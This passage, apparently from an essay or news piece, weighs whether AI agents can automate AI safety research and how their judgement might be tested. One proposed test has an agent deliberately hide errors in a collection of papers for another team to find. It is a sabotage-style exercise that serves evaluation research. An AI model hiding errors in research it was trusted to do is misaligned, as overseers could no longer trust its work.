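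Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for poor research taste, leaving evaluation as the main bottleneck. This would still leave the hardest part of a safety assessment undone. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Even if they improved all ten scores, someone would still have to decide what to conclude from them about a more powerful model and how far to treat them as separate evidence. Anthropic hopes that better methods of learning from weak supervision could eventually be used to train agents to judge fuzzier work, but it has not yet shown this.

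Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such judgement on research whose results are known but too recent for the agents to have learned about. Agents could also forecast groups of related events, which would show whether they can combine correlated evidence. In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to help find them.
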